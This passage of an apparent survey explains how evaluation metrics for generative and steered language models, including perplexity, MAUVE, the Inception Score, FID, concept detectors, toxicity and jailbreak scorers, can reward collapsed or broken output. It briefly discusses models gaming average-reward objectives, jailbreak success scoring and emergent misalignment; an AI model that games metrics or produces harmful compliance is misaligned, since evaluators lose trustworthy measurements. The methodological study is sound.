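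Each additional score of this kind raises the number of texts needed by only one. Collecting more samples makes the averages more precise but adds no information about variety. The choice of scorer doesn't matter either. A person or a language model judge can reject Periodic-400 at a glance, but neither can notice that a good text is the thousandth copy if they grade each text separately.

### Simple comparisons between outputs

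Counting exact duplicates takes the least computation of any check, but it misses copies with small edits. Jiang and colleagues changed only the names and numbers in one article to produce a collection with no exact duplicates, even though the versions had the same token at 986 of 1,024 positions.

A somewhat better check is to compute the token entropy of all outputs pooled together and subtract the average token entropy of the individual outputs. The difference is large when the outputs are about different things, because the pooled text then uses a much wider vocabulary than any one output. It was 2.08 for real web text, 0.21 for the edited article and 0 for exact copies. It would also be 0 for texts that use the same words in different orders, even if their meanings were very different.

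Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences the outputs share with each other, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. In Franca and Tong's comparison, real text scored 0.050, CoBit-M 0.545 and Periodic-400 1.000. Mirror repeats itself within each text but scored only 0.053, because each text starts from new random tokens. Evaluators therefore also need to count repetition within each text.

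Franca and Tong also tried to correct perplexity itself. They measured how much the token at each position varied across outputs, then divided perplexity by the exponential of the average. This removed Periodic-400's advantage, but Mirror got a better corrected score than any trained diffusion model, because its tokens at each position vary freely across outputs even though the second half of each text adds nothing new.

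### Judging outputs in groups

Word-based comparisons can't establish whether two texts differ in meaning. Amin and colleagues therefore propose GroupEval, in which a language model reads eight outputs from one generator together, without being told which generator wrote them. It first marks empty or unreadable texts as invalid. It then grades each text on readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degeneration, and sorts the valid texts into kinds with meaningfully different content. Texts that differ only in phrasing or names count as the same kind.

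The average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, is the quality score. The variety score is

10 · (V / n) · (−Σ p log p) / log n,

where n is the number of outputs in the group, V is the number of valid ones, and p is the share of the valid outputs that belong to each kind. In the table, each letter stands for a kind of text and × for an invalid one.

| Group of eight | Variety score |
|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 0 |
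| AAAAAAAB | 1.81 |
| AAAABBBB | 3.33 |
| ABCD×××× | 3.33 |
| ABCDEFGH | 10 |

A generator that produces only two distinct texts can't score above 3.33, whatever its perplexity and token entropy. Gibberish lowers the score because it counts as invalid text.

Amin and colleagues used this method to compare MDLM, a diffusion model from 2024, with DiDi-Instruct, a newer model designed to write well in few steps. They collected 40 outputs from each model in each of eight cases, which combined four step counts with two sampling settings. DiDi-Instruct had the better output perplexity in every case with each of two scorers, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. The judge rated MDLM higher for variety in all eight cases and higher for quality in seven. In the eighth, with 16 steps and standard sampling, DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 4.6 times better and both models scored 3.77 for quality, but DiDi-Instruct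 scored 4.27 for variety against MDLM's 6.88. DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole chunks of sensible sentences, and such repetition is easy to predict and can keep token entropy high.

The result shows that a large lead in perplexity can bring no visible gain in quality. It doesn't establish that MDLM writes better, because only two of its seven leads in quality were statistically clear and a single judge model gave all the grades.

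Lower perplexity still went with higher judged quality among different settings of the same model, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.93. When both models were pooled, the correlation was only about −0.2. Franca and Tong, however, found that perplexity agreed closely with one judge's ranking of twelve trained models. Perplexity may often track how well undamaged models write, but an evaluator can't assume that a steered model is still undamaged.

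### Lower token entropy can accompany more variety

Token entropy can fall when a model collapses, but a fall doesn't always mean the generator is worse. Amin and colleagues found a case where treating any fall as a warning would have led them to reject the better generator. They left MDLM's weights unchanged but lowered its temperature from 1 to 0.9 and used less precise random numbers, which made rare tokens even rarer.

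| Steps | Token entropy | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.79 → 5.35 | 3.85 → 4.36 | 6.00 → 7.57 |
| 64 | 5.71 → 5.27 | 4.69 → 5.00 | 8.28 → 8.79 |
| 256 | 5.66 → 5.13 | 4.92 → 5.99 | 8.67 → 9.02 |
| 1,024 | 5.63 → 5.01 | 5.15 → 5.47 | 8.07 → 8.75 |

Token entropy fell in every case, while judged quality and variety rose. With 16 steps, the share of invalid outputs dropped from 13.3% to 6.6%. The valid outputs also became more varied, with a group containing the equivalent of 5.7 equally common kinds of text, up from 4.7. Much of the original token entropy probably came from out-of-place words. The standard setting had higher token entropy than real web text, and random words raise token entropy without giving a reader anything new.

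Four other judge models agreed that quality had improved at all four step counts. Variety rose less consistently, in 16 of the 20 combinations of judge and step count. Deciding whether two texts are of the same kind is harder than deciding whether one is readable, and across a wider set of MDLM outputs, the judges' rankings agreed less on variety than on quality.

Scoring stories in groups of eight detects severe collapse, but a model could lose most of its range without a visible change in the score. If a model can write only 100 kinds of story and picks among them at random, all eight stories in a group will be of different kinds 75% of the time, so the group gets the full 10 points. Larger groups would be more sensitive, but they give the judge more to compare, and scores from groups of different sizes aren't comparable.

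### Comparing outputs with reference text

Another metric, MAUVE, measures how closely a collection of outputs matches a collection of reference texts. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, groups these lists into clusters, and compares the share of outputs in each cluster with the share of reference texts. If the generator always writes the same text, all its outputs land in one cluster while the reference texts are spread over many, so MAUVE drops close to zero.

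Energy distance works with distances between texts, again represented as lists of numbers. If X and X′ are random reference texts and Y and Y′ random outputs, it is

2 · E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where E stands for the average. Suppose that reference texts are 10 units apart on average. Outputs with the same spread would give 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. Now suppose the generator has one output, a typical text at an average distance of 7 from the reference texts. The last term disappears, because the outputs don't differ at all, and the result is 14 − 10 − 0 = 4. A collapsed generator can't hide by choosing a representative text.

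Jiang and colleagues tested what MAUVE notices by altering collections of 512 short web texts:

| Change to the collection | Output perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.96 | 0.960 |
| One selected text, 512 copies | 2.46 | 0.004 |
| 64 texts, eight copies each | 25.69 | 0.057 |
| 256 texts, two copies each | 25.94 | 0.887 |
| 13 foreign tokens spliced into the middle of every text | 44.25 | 0.958 |
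| Four blocks of every text rearranged | 49.65 | 0.954 |
| Every space doubled | 14.31 | 0.073 |

MAUVE detected the copied texts that perplexity missed or scored as better. But it hardly changed when every text had a foreign fragment in the middle or had its parts in the wrong order, while perplexity rose sharply in both cases. The two measures miss different problems, which is a good reason to use both. Doubling the spaces, which a reader would barely notice, drastically reduced the MAUVE score and improved perplexity.

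MAUVE also depends heavily on its settings. For the collection of 64 texts with eight copies each, the score was 0.68 with 16 clusters, 0.20 with 32 and 0.02 with 64. Franca and Tong found that every trained model scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024, and that one model fell from fourth to eighth place as the sample grew. Their results depended more on the language model that turned the texts into numbers than on the distance formula, and changing that language model moved one generator from second place to ninth. A MAUVE score from one study therefore can't be used as a passing threshold in another.

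Rare failures are harder to find. In Jiang and colleagues' distance measure, which works much like energy distance, replacing a share ε of good outputs with bad ones raises the score in proportion to ε². If 1% of outputs are broken, the score rises only a ten-thousandth as much as it would if all were broken. Counting failures directly works better but needs enough samples. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 512.

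All these measures need a suitable reference. For a diffusion model trained on web pages, other web pages are the obvious choice. For a steered chat model, an evaluator can use the unsteered model's answers to the same prompts, and compare two separate batches of unsteered answers to see how much they differ by chance. However, a model successfully steered toward carrots should give very different answers from the unsteered model, and a distance measure alone can't separate this intended change from a loss of variety. Texts about carrots, written by people or by a model prompted to discuss them, are a fairer reference.

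The result also depends on which prompts are used. Sampling many answers to one prompt tests whether the model can vary its reply, while comparing answers to unrelated prompts tests whether it is still responding to the question. A model that says "Yes, that is correct" to everything fails both tests. A model that gives one fixed but suitable answer to each question fails only the first, and its users may want fixed answers to factual questions.

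### How preference training narrows a chat model's answers

Ordinary chat models have lost some variety in their outputs before anyone steers them. Developers train them on human preferences, either through a reward model or directly on pairs of answers where people preferred one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released copies from every training stage. Across 13 models, 15 tasks and four measures of diversity, the same training method narrowed the outputs by different amounts depending on the data used earlier in training. The loss was in the models' weights and wasn't caused by having them write out their reasoning before answering.

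Training on example answers can also make a model's outputs less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the largest loss of variety occurs at this stage in some model families and during later preference training in others. In the paper's own experiments, some models gave answers that were less varied than the target texts, while others gave answers that were more varied. Fine-tuning on examples could bring either kind closer to the targets' level of variety.

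Preference training has a more systematic tendency to narrow. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that it greatly over-represents the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model gives both equally often. The usual training objective rewards preferred answers and adds a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of A over B are

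(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the model gives answer A 60% of the time, which matches the population. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and it gives answer A 98% of the time. In this way, a mild preference between two synonyms can almost eliminate one of them.

Narrowing can occur even without a majority preference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes it. If two answers earn the same reward, any mixture of them has the same average, so the objective does not favor keeping both. An answer that comes up more often by chance is also reinforced more often, which makes it more frequent still. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its probability. Average reward is another metric that scores each output separately, so a model can maximize it by always writing the same top-scoring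 answer. Training a model to agree with its own majority answer, discussed below, is an extreme case.

Researchers disagree about how much of this narrowing is harmful. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that it does harm, because people with minority preferences get answers meant for someone else and models become highly confident whether or not they are right. Methods that solve a hard problem by sampling many attempts also work less well if the attempts are all alike. Narrowing can harm readers as a group even when each user benefits. A 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that AI help can raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar.

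Some of the lost variety may have been errors, off-topic replies and odd word choices. The MDLM experiment shows that removing such material can lower a word-based diversity score while giving readers more distinct content. Some models are also more varied than their target texts, so more variety isn't always better. An evaluator can count variety only among correct or usable answers, and compare it with how much people's answers to the same question vary. A narrower range is easier to defend for arithmetic, where people's correct answers also agree, than for stories or political questions, where their answers differ.

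## Scoring a property the model should show

A model steered to talk about carrots can produce readable, varied text that has nothing to do with them. Evaluators therefore use a detector, a program that scores how strongly a text shows the target property. The detector is usually a trained classifier, a measure of similarity between embeddings, or a probe on a model's activations. All three can give their highest score to a text that contains only the target word.

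### Why the bare target word scores so well

A classifier learns from labeled examples, such as positive and negative film reviews, and returns a probability for each label. In the simplest kind, every word has a weight, the weights of the words in a text add up to a total t, and the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Suppose "wonderful" has a weight of 3, "was" has −0.1, and "the" and "film" have 0. "The film was wonderful" then has a total of 2.9 and a probability of 95%, while "Wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful" has a total of 12 and a probability of 99.9994%.

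Modern classifiers are neural networks that take word order into account, but they can have the same weakness if they were trained only on real reviews. Their probabilities for "positive" and "negative" must add up to 1, so they have no output for text that isn't a review.

Developers also use classifiers to guide a model toward a sentiment or topic. A common scheme picks each token z with a probability proportional to

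p(z) · c(z)^λ,

where p(z) is the language model's probability for the token, c(z) is the classifier's probability that the text has the property once z is added, and λ sets the strength. As λ grows, the classifier outweighs the language model, until the software picks whatever token raises the classifier's confidence most. If the same classifier then grades the text, a high score shows only that the guidance did its job.

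Embedding similarity uses a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the text's list and that of the concept's name. As a rough picture, split the text's list into a part of length a that points toward "carrot" and a part of length b, at right angles to it, for everything else. The similarity is then

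a / √(a² + b²).

A text equally about carrots and gardening scores 0.71, and one only about carrots scores 1. A good story needs people, places and events, and each of them lowers the score.

A probe is a small classifier that works on activations. The simplest kind computes w · h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are learned from examples. If the evaluator reads the activations while steering adds αv to h, the score changes by α(w · v) even if the text stays the same, so the probe is measuring the intervention itself. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the finished text to the unsteered model and probing its activations. However, they usually average the activations over all tokens, so a text that only repeats the target word can still get an extreme score.

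### Concept similarity and sameness among outputs

The carrot loop scored high on an embedding similarity that Macocco and colleagues call concept similarity. Across the 48 combinations of model and method, average concept similarity had a rank correlation of 0.97 with concept presence as graded by a judge model. Concept similarity is therefore a useful way to rank methods by how much of the concept they get into the text, and it takes little compute. But the judge's instructions were to ignore grammar and coherence when grading presence, so the close agreement doesn't show that either measure penalizes broken text.

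The scores of individual texts show the problem more clearly:

| Text | Concept similarity |
|---|---|
| A sentence about London, scored for "carrot" | −0.001 |
| The opening of a tale about a young rabbit, scored for "carrot" | 0.224 |
| Average text with the judge's top grade for presence, all concepts | 0.391 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and beta-carotene | 0.542 |
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 0.600 |
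| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 0.699 |

The question is grammatical, so a high similarity doesn't prove that a text is damaged. The question scores well because it is short and mentions little besides the carrot. The loop scores well above the average for top-graded texts for much the same reason. An evaluator who chooses the steering strength with the highest similarity therefore selects for texts that mention little else.

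Macocco and colleagues also found that concept presence rose with the similarity among a model's outputs. They attributed this partly to the shared topic and partly to degenerate cases in which models repeated the concept over and over.

The sample texts give a rough idea of how much similarity among outputs is legitimate. The beta-carotene passage has a similarity of 0.10 to both the London sentence and the rabbit tale, but 0.43 to the carrot question. Moving from mixed subjects to carrots can therefore raise the similarity among outputs about fourfold without any damage. The passage's similarity to the loop is 0.47, close to its similarity to the question, so a single average can't show whether outputs are similar because they share a topic or because they have broken down in the same way.

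The fairer reference is again a set of texts from a model prompted to discuss carrots, and outputs are suspicious only if they are more similar to each other than those texts are. An evaluator can also delete the target word from every output before comparing them. Good texts about carrots would still differ, because one might discuss vitamins and another a rabbit, but an output that repeats the word in a loop would be almost empty.

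### The Inception Score

Image researchers ran into the limits of classifier confidence years earlier. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, wanted an automatic substitute for human ratings of generated images, because the ratings varied with the setup of the task and the raters' motivation. They gave each image to Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and computed

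exp(E KL(p(y|x)‖p(y))).

Here p(y|x) is the class probabilities for an image x, p(y) is the average of these over all images, and E is the average over images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. The score is high if Inception assigns most of the probability to one class for each image and the images cover many classes. A generator that always produces the same image gets the lowest possible score, 1, because p(y|x) and p(y) are then identical.

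Suppose a generator has exactly one image for each of the 1,000 classes and uses them all equally often, and Inception assigns each image to its class with p(y|x) = 1. Then p(y) is 1/1,000 for every class, so the divergence is log(1 / (1/1,000)) = log 1,000 and the score is 1,000, the maximum. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) points out that the score ignores variety within a class. A generator that produces only one image of each dog breed scores as well as one that can produce many different dogs of each breed.

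Images that don't look like anything can also get a high Inception Score. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, started with random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the probability of a chosen class. The resulting images scored 986, while real photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train Inception, score about 63 to 66.

Their simplest example shows why. Suppose the real data are numbers from two equally common classes, both normally distributed with variance 2, one centered on −1 and the other on 1. The ideal classifier gives a number x a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) of belonging to the second class. This probability is 73% for x = 1, the most typical member of the class, and 99.995% for x = 10, which almost never occurs in the real data. The generator with the best Inception Score outputs only plus and minus infinity. This is extremal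 Goodhart, and strong steering can produce it in text too.

Salimans and colleagues found that their score agreed well with human judgment, and Barratt and Sharma accept that it does over much of the range where people use it. The agreement held for images that generators produced in normal use, but not for images made to raise the score.

### What replaced the Inception Score

The standard metric for images is now the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It ignores Inception's class labels and compares the network's internal features for generated and real images. For a single feature, the distance is

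(μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²,

where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and r and g stand for real and generated. The full version covers 2,048 features and the correlations between them. Lower is better. A generator with one image per class usually loses some of the spread of real images, so FID can penalize it.

But a good FID has also become too easy to achieve. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that real images held out of the training set have an FID of 1.68, while many recent generators reach about 1.5 or lower. By this measure, the generated images are more realistic than real ones, although people can still tell them apart. Training directly on FID lowered one generator's FID to 0.72. Models trained on features from newer networks looked better but had a worse FID.

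One reason is that FID uses features from a recognition network. These networks learn to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice, because a dog is recognizable even in a blurry image. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that versions of FID built on newer recognition networks have the same weakness. FID also depends on technical details such as resizing and JPEG compression, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that in extreme cases, degrading the images further improves the score.

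A good match to a reference collection can also conflict with the quality of single images. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that giving an image generator more refinement steps improved its average score from ImageReward, a model that rates single images, but made its FID worse. About two-thirds of the increase in FID came from a drift toward simple compositions, which were less common in the reference photographs. Lee and Kim also cite work in which tuning a generator's settings for the lowest FID produced the worst individual images. ImageReward is itself a proxy, so the conflict doesn't prove that FID was the metric at fault.

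### Detectors that respond to damage

A detector for text can also give a high score because steering has changed the text in some general way. *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, the watermarking study, tested for this with a random steering direction, which has no meaning. For each direction, it trained a probe to tell steered from unsteered text, then measured how often a random steered text got a higher score than a random unsteered one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results at a steering strength of 0.4, after software had paraphrased the texts:

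| Steering direction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Formality | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Complexity | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment | above 0.86 | 0.64 |

The random direction was easier to detect than every meaningful one except sentiment on the Llama model. The probe's 0.90 for formality on Qwen therefore does not by itself show that it detected formal language. A simpler probe that used only length, word variety and punctuation reached 0.90 for the random direction on Qwen and 0.81 for sentiment on Llama, which suggests that much of the signal could come from surface changes.

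These probes learned to recognize any effect of steering. A sentiment classifier trained on human reviews is probably less likely to label randomly steered text as positive, so the result applies most directly to detectors trained on steered outputs. An evaluator can run the same control on any other detector to see how it labels damaged text.

### A classifier that grades tense

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter score for grammatical steering. The researchers steered a Llama and a Qwen model toward a tense, such as the past, or an aspect, such as the progressive in "she is driving". They fed each output to the unsteered model and used probes to identify the output's tense and aspect. These probes were almost always right on ordinary test sentences.

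Their main score is

efficacy = (outputs that show the target and are not degenerate) / (all outputs).

An output counts as degenerate if it has no verb or too much repetition. When the models wrote a sentence of their own choice, efficacy for tense was 94% on Llama and 96% on Qwen, and for aspect it was 66% and 51%. When they had to copy or convert a given sentence, the results ranged from 18% to 73%.

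The same formula would work for sentiment or topic, with a text classifier in place of the probe. It excludes loops but still counts some outputs that a user would reject. Without steering, Llama answered one request for a sentence with "The sun is shining brightly in the sky." Steered toward the present tense, it wrote about being a 25-year-old student in the United States. This counts as a success because the new sentence is readable and in the present tense, although changing the tense didn't require changing the subject. Llama also had to copy "He has thought about this" and, when steered toward the past, wrote "He had not thought about anything else," which has the right tense but the wrong meaning. Klerings and colleagues warn that their four main metrics don't capture such changes, and they measured topic shift separately.

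They also searched all layers and a range of strengths and reported the setting with the highest efficacy. Because they used the same probes to choose the setting and to score it, the published percentages are somewhat optimistic.

### Targets that look like damage

Tense is a convenient target because a reader can tell a correct past-tense sentence from a broken one. Readers can't always do this with other targets. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people to rate steered texts. They left out concepts such as punctuation marks and function words (like "the" and "of") because, they explain, successful steering toward these concepts is indistinguishable from degraded text. For example, a model steered toward commas would get a high score from the detector if it put one after every word.

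A filter for broken text doesn't help here, because it would remove the successes along with the failures. The same problem arises with any target that is itself a symptom of degeneration, such as repetition, confusion or very short answers. Sometimes an evaluator can set a target range instead of treating more as better. For example, steering toward commas might count as successful if the text has between eight and twelve commas per 100 words and readers still find it clear. If no one can describe how a successful text would differ from a broken one, the target is unsuitable for testing a steering method.

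### Checking a detector's result

A random-direction control shows how much of a score would come from any disturbance to the model. The evaluator steers along several random directions and subtracts their average score from the target direction's score. Using the same steering strength isn't enough for a fair comparison, because some directions damage the model more than others. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, steering Llama at a strength of 0.4 raised perplexity to 1.03 times its normal level along the complexity direction and 1.98 times along the random direction. The comparison should therefore include settings where both directions cause similar damage.

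Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, add a control with a competing concept. To test steering toward Paris, for example, they compute

log p(Paris) − log p(Tokyo)

for the next word of a neutral prompt. The Paris direction has to raise this difference, the Tokyo direction has to lower it, and random directions must not raise it. The subtraction matters because damage can make many unlikely words more likely. If the probabilities of "Paris" and "Tokyo" both rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, a detector that looks only at "Paris" records a tenfold gain, while the difference stays the same. In their tests on 17 models, the effect rose with steering strength, peaked and then fell as the steering degraded the output. They also compare results with those for made-up concepts, to see what score the procedure gives when there is nothing to find.

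Choosing a setting and testing it on the same examples inflates the result. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 settings, each with a true success rate of 60%, on 50 outputs each. The best setting will typically appear to succeed about 77% of the time, by luck alone. Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layer and strength on some concepts and scoring on others. They also looked for single neurons that respond to one concept. In one model, a measure of these neurons' selectivity fell from about 6 on the examples used to choose them to about 2 on new examples, and several concepts did worse than the made-up concepts.

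Testing on new examples removes the effect of luck but not the detector's bias, because a classifier that gives loops high scores will also do so on new prompts. A second detector that wasn't used in the tuning can reveal this bias if it works differently from the first. Two embedding models may both give a high score to "carrots are carrot", so it might be better to pair an embedding model with a person, or with a classifier whose training examples included loops labeled as failures.

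None of these controls rules out output that just repeats the target word. A loop about carrots beats a random direction, which is unlikely to produce carrots, and a loop about Paris passes the comparison with Tokyo. The evaluator also has to count readable hits, which are fluent outputs that show the target. Xenos and colleagues did this for 20-turn conversations, with a judge model grading each reply. The table compares the first three turns with the last three for three steering methods. CAA is the common method, which subtracts one average activation from another, RepE is an older alternative, and CCS is Xenos and colleagues' own method.

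| Method | Shows the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |

CAA fell into repetition loops, and only one in ten of its replies was still both fluent and on the concept. Even so, its concept score held steady, and RepE's rose slightly.

Evaluators have to check each output for both the concept and fluency, because the separate averages don't determine how many outputs have both. Among CAA's early replies, 51% showed the concept and 65% were fluent, so the share with both could have been anywhere from 16% to 51%.

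## Scoring a behavior the model should have lost

A broken model passes a test more easily when the aim is to remove a behavior than when it is to add one. Repetitive text about carrots can fool a topic detector only because it contains the word "carrot". But if an evaluator counts insults, leaked secrets or harmful instructions and treats a low count as success, any text without them passes, including an empty one.

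The error can also be in the opposite direction, depending on how the evaluator defines the unwanted behavior. The table shows how a model would score if it responded to every prompt by writing nothing or repeating a harmless phrase.

| What the evaluator measures | Score of the broken model | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs, according to a classifier | Close to 0% | The model is polite |
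| Harmful requests that it didn't refuse | 100% | The model is dangerous |
| Harmful requests that it answered with harmful content | 0% | The model is safe |
| Harmless requests that it refused | 0% | The model is helpful |
| Difference in how it treats two groups | None | The model is fair |
| Overlap with an answer it should have forgotten | Close to 0% | The model has forgotten |

### Toxicity and bias

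A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that people would find a text offensive. Suppose a model's outputs average 0.10 on such a classifier. After an intervention, 70% of the outputs still average 0.10, and the other 30% are meaningless text that scores 0.01. The new overall average is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.073, which is 27% lower, although the readable texts are as toxic as before.

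*A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier detoxification methods that differed in how well they guarded against this kind of damage. Quark, from 2022, trains a model with a reward for low toxicity and a penalty for moving far from the original model. Its developers also used it to reduce repetition. A 2023 method takes the change in weights that fine-tuning on unwanted text would cause and subtracts it from the original model. The survey rates reinforcement learning methods such as Quark high for preserving a model's other abilities and the subtraction method low. A toxicity score alone can't show that difference, because a damaged model may also write few insults.

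A classifier can score broken text as either polite or toxic, depending on which words the model repeats. Braun and colleagues' summaries, for example, contained loops of toxic words. A model can also lower its toxicity score without breaking, by avoiding subjects that the classifier associates with insults. An evaluator can check for this by asking the model about those subjects and grading whether the answers are useful.

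Bias tests often compare two prompts that differ only in a detail such as an applicant's sex, and measure how much the answers differ. A model that replies "Yes, that is correct" to both prompts appears unbiased because its answers are identical. Other tests make the model choose between a stereotyped answer and its opposite, with 50% as the unbiased result. Random guessing also gives 50%, as does always choosing the first option if the stereotyped answer comes first half the time. Adding questions with a clear right answer, such as which of two applicants has the required license, reveals these failures.

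### Harmful requests and refusals

Safety tests send a model harmful requests and report the share that succeeds. The simplest scoring method, keyword matching, searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts the reply as harmful compliance if it finds none. Gibberish contains no such phrase, so this method overstates the danger. A graded evaluator, a language model that also rates how specific and convincing the reply is, gives useless text a low grade. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the mean success rate for one group of attacks fell from 96.0% to 2.7% when a graded evaluator replaced keyword matching.

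Counting only harmful content has the opposite weakness, since a model that can no longer write a sentence gets a perfect 0%.

Both errors can occur with a single judge. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, steered models toward refusal whenever a classifier flagged a prompt as harmful. A guard model then decided whether each reply was unsafe. These are some of the results for Falcon-Mamba, a model with 7 billion parameters:

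| Steering | Replies judged harmful | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| An earlier method | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Their method, with replies of up to 256 tokens | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| The same method at a higher strength | 48.5% | 0.0% |

Both the earlier method and the new one broke about nine in ten replies. The harmfulness rate alone would suggest that the earlier method made the model slightly more dangerous and the new one made it much safer. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the earlier method's 100% rate to repetitive text that the judge counted as compliance, and they don't present the new method's 17.5% as a working defense. At that length, no strength they tried both kept replies coherent and made the model safer.

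When replies were limited to 64 tokens, the same strength had lowered the rate to 5.0%, and the replies were real refusals. Evaluators therefore have to check coherence at the length users will see.

### Screening for coherence

Bosco and Srinivasan screened replies for broken text while choosing steering strengths. They counted a reply as degenerate if its most frequent token made up more than 40% of all tokens, or if its type-token ratio (distinct tokens divided by all tokens) was below 0.3. The "singular" loop quoted in the first section would fail if the screen counted words, because "singular" is four of its nine words, or 44%.

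A second screen, used for other experiments, requires at least half of a reply's word pairs to be distinct and no word to make up more than 30% of the reply. The two screens gave the same verdict on 88.1% of 750 replies. The second caught repeated phrases such as "the product is that the product is", which the first missed, but it also rejected some replies only because they were very short. Only one choice of steering strength might have changed under a different screen, and repeating that choice with both screens led to the same strength.

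Like other repetition counts, both screens can pass a string of unrelated words. The limit of 0.3 also suits short replies better than long ones, because common words such as "the" recur and a coherent text of several thousand words can fall below it.

### What happens when evaluators drop broken answers

Evaluators can use a screen to count broken answers or to drop them before scoring the rest. Researchers often drop them when studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A judge grades each answer for coherence and harm, and the researchers exclude answers below a coherence cutoff. The cutoff makes sense because incoherent answers provide no evidence about whether a model has acquired harmful aims, and a judge's grades for them are mostly noise.

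But a filter also removes the evidence that an intervention has broken the model. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent answers, and 20 of them are harmful. A developer steers it to reduce the harm and asks the same questions again. Now 60 answers are incoherent, 36 are coherent and harmless, and 4 are coherent and harmful.

| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, as a share of all answers | 20% | 4% |
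| Harmful, as a share of coherent answers | 20% | 10% |
| Coherent and harmless, as a share of all answers | 80% | 36% |
| Incoherent, as a share of all answers | 0% | 60% |

If the developer reports only the filtered rate, steering will seem to have halved the harm even if it made no answer less harmful. For example, steering could have broken 16 of the 20 harmful answers and 44 of the 80 harmless ones, and left the other 40 unchanged. Of those 40, 4 are harmful, which gives the same 10%.

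This happens whenever harmful replies are more likely to become incoherent than harmless ones. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, the earlier steering method made most replies to harmful prompts incoherent, while replies to harmless prompts stayed coherent because the steering never switched on for them. A filter applied to all the replies together would have removed mainly those to harmful prompts.

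Reporting the dropped share fixes the worst of the problem, since a reader who sees "10% harmful, 60% dropped" knows that something went wrong. The reader can also work out the range of possible results. For 100 answers, these figures mean that 4 of the 40 remaining answers were harmful, so if all 60 dropped answers had been coherent, the total number of harmful answers could have been anywhere from 4 to 64.

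A fairer comparison uses only the questions that got a coherent answer both before and after steering. In this example, 4 of those 40 questions got harmful answers before and 4 after, so the apparent improvement disappears. However, this comparison leaves out the other 60 questions, and a model that breaks on 60% of questions has failed regardless of how it answers the rest.

### How unlearning tests work

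Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain training data, such as a private person's details or a copyrighted book. The strict goal is a model that behaves like one trained from the start without that data. Retraining from scratch usually costs too much, so developers modify the existing model and need a way to test whether it still reflects the data.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test in which the comparison is practical. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned small models on the full set. An unlearning method has to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Since no other training data mentions them, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors never learned the facts to be forgotten, and it serves as the reference model.

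The test uses three scores for each question. The first is the probability of the correct answer a given the question q, adjusted for the number of tokens |a|:

P(a | q)^(1/|a|).

The second, ROUGE-L recall, compares the model's own answer with the correct one. It finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the number of words in the correct answer.

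The third score is the truth ratio, R, which divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a correct one, all adjusted for length. For example, one of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. If the model gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.6 and versions naming other genres an average of 0.3, R is 0.5. A model that knows nothing about her might have an R near 1. Later studies often report the inverted truth ratio, max(0, 1 − R), so that a lower number means more forgetting, as with the other two scores.

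### Which unlearning scores a collapsed model passes

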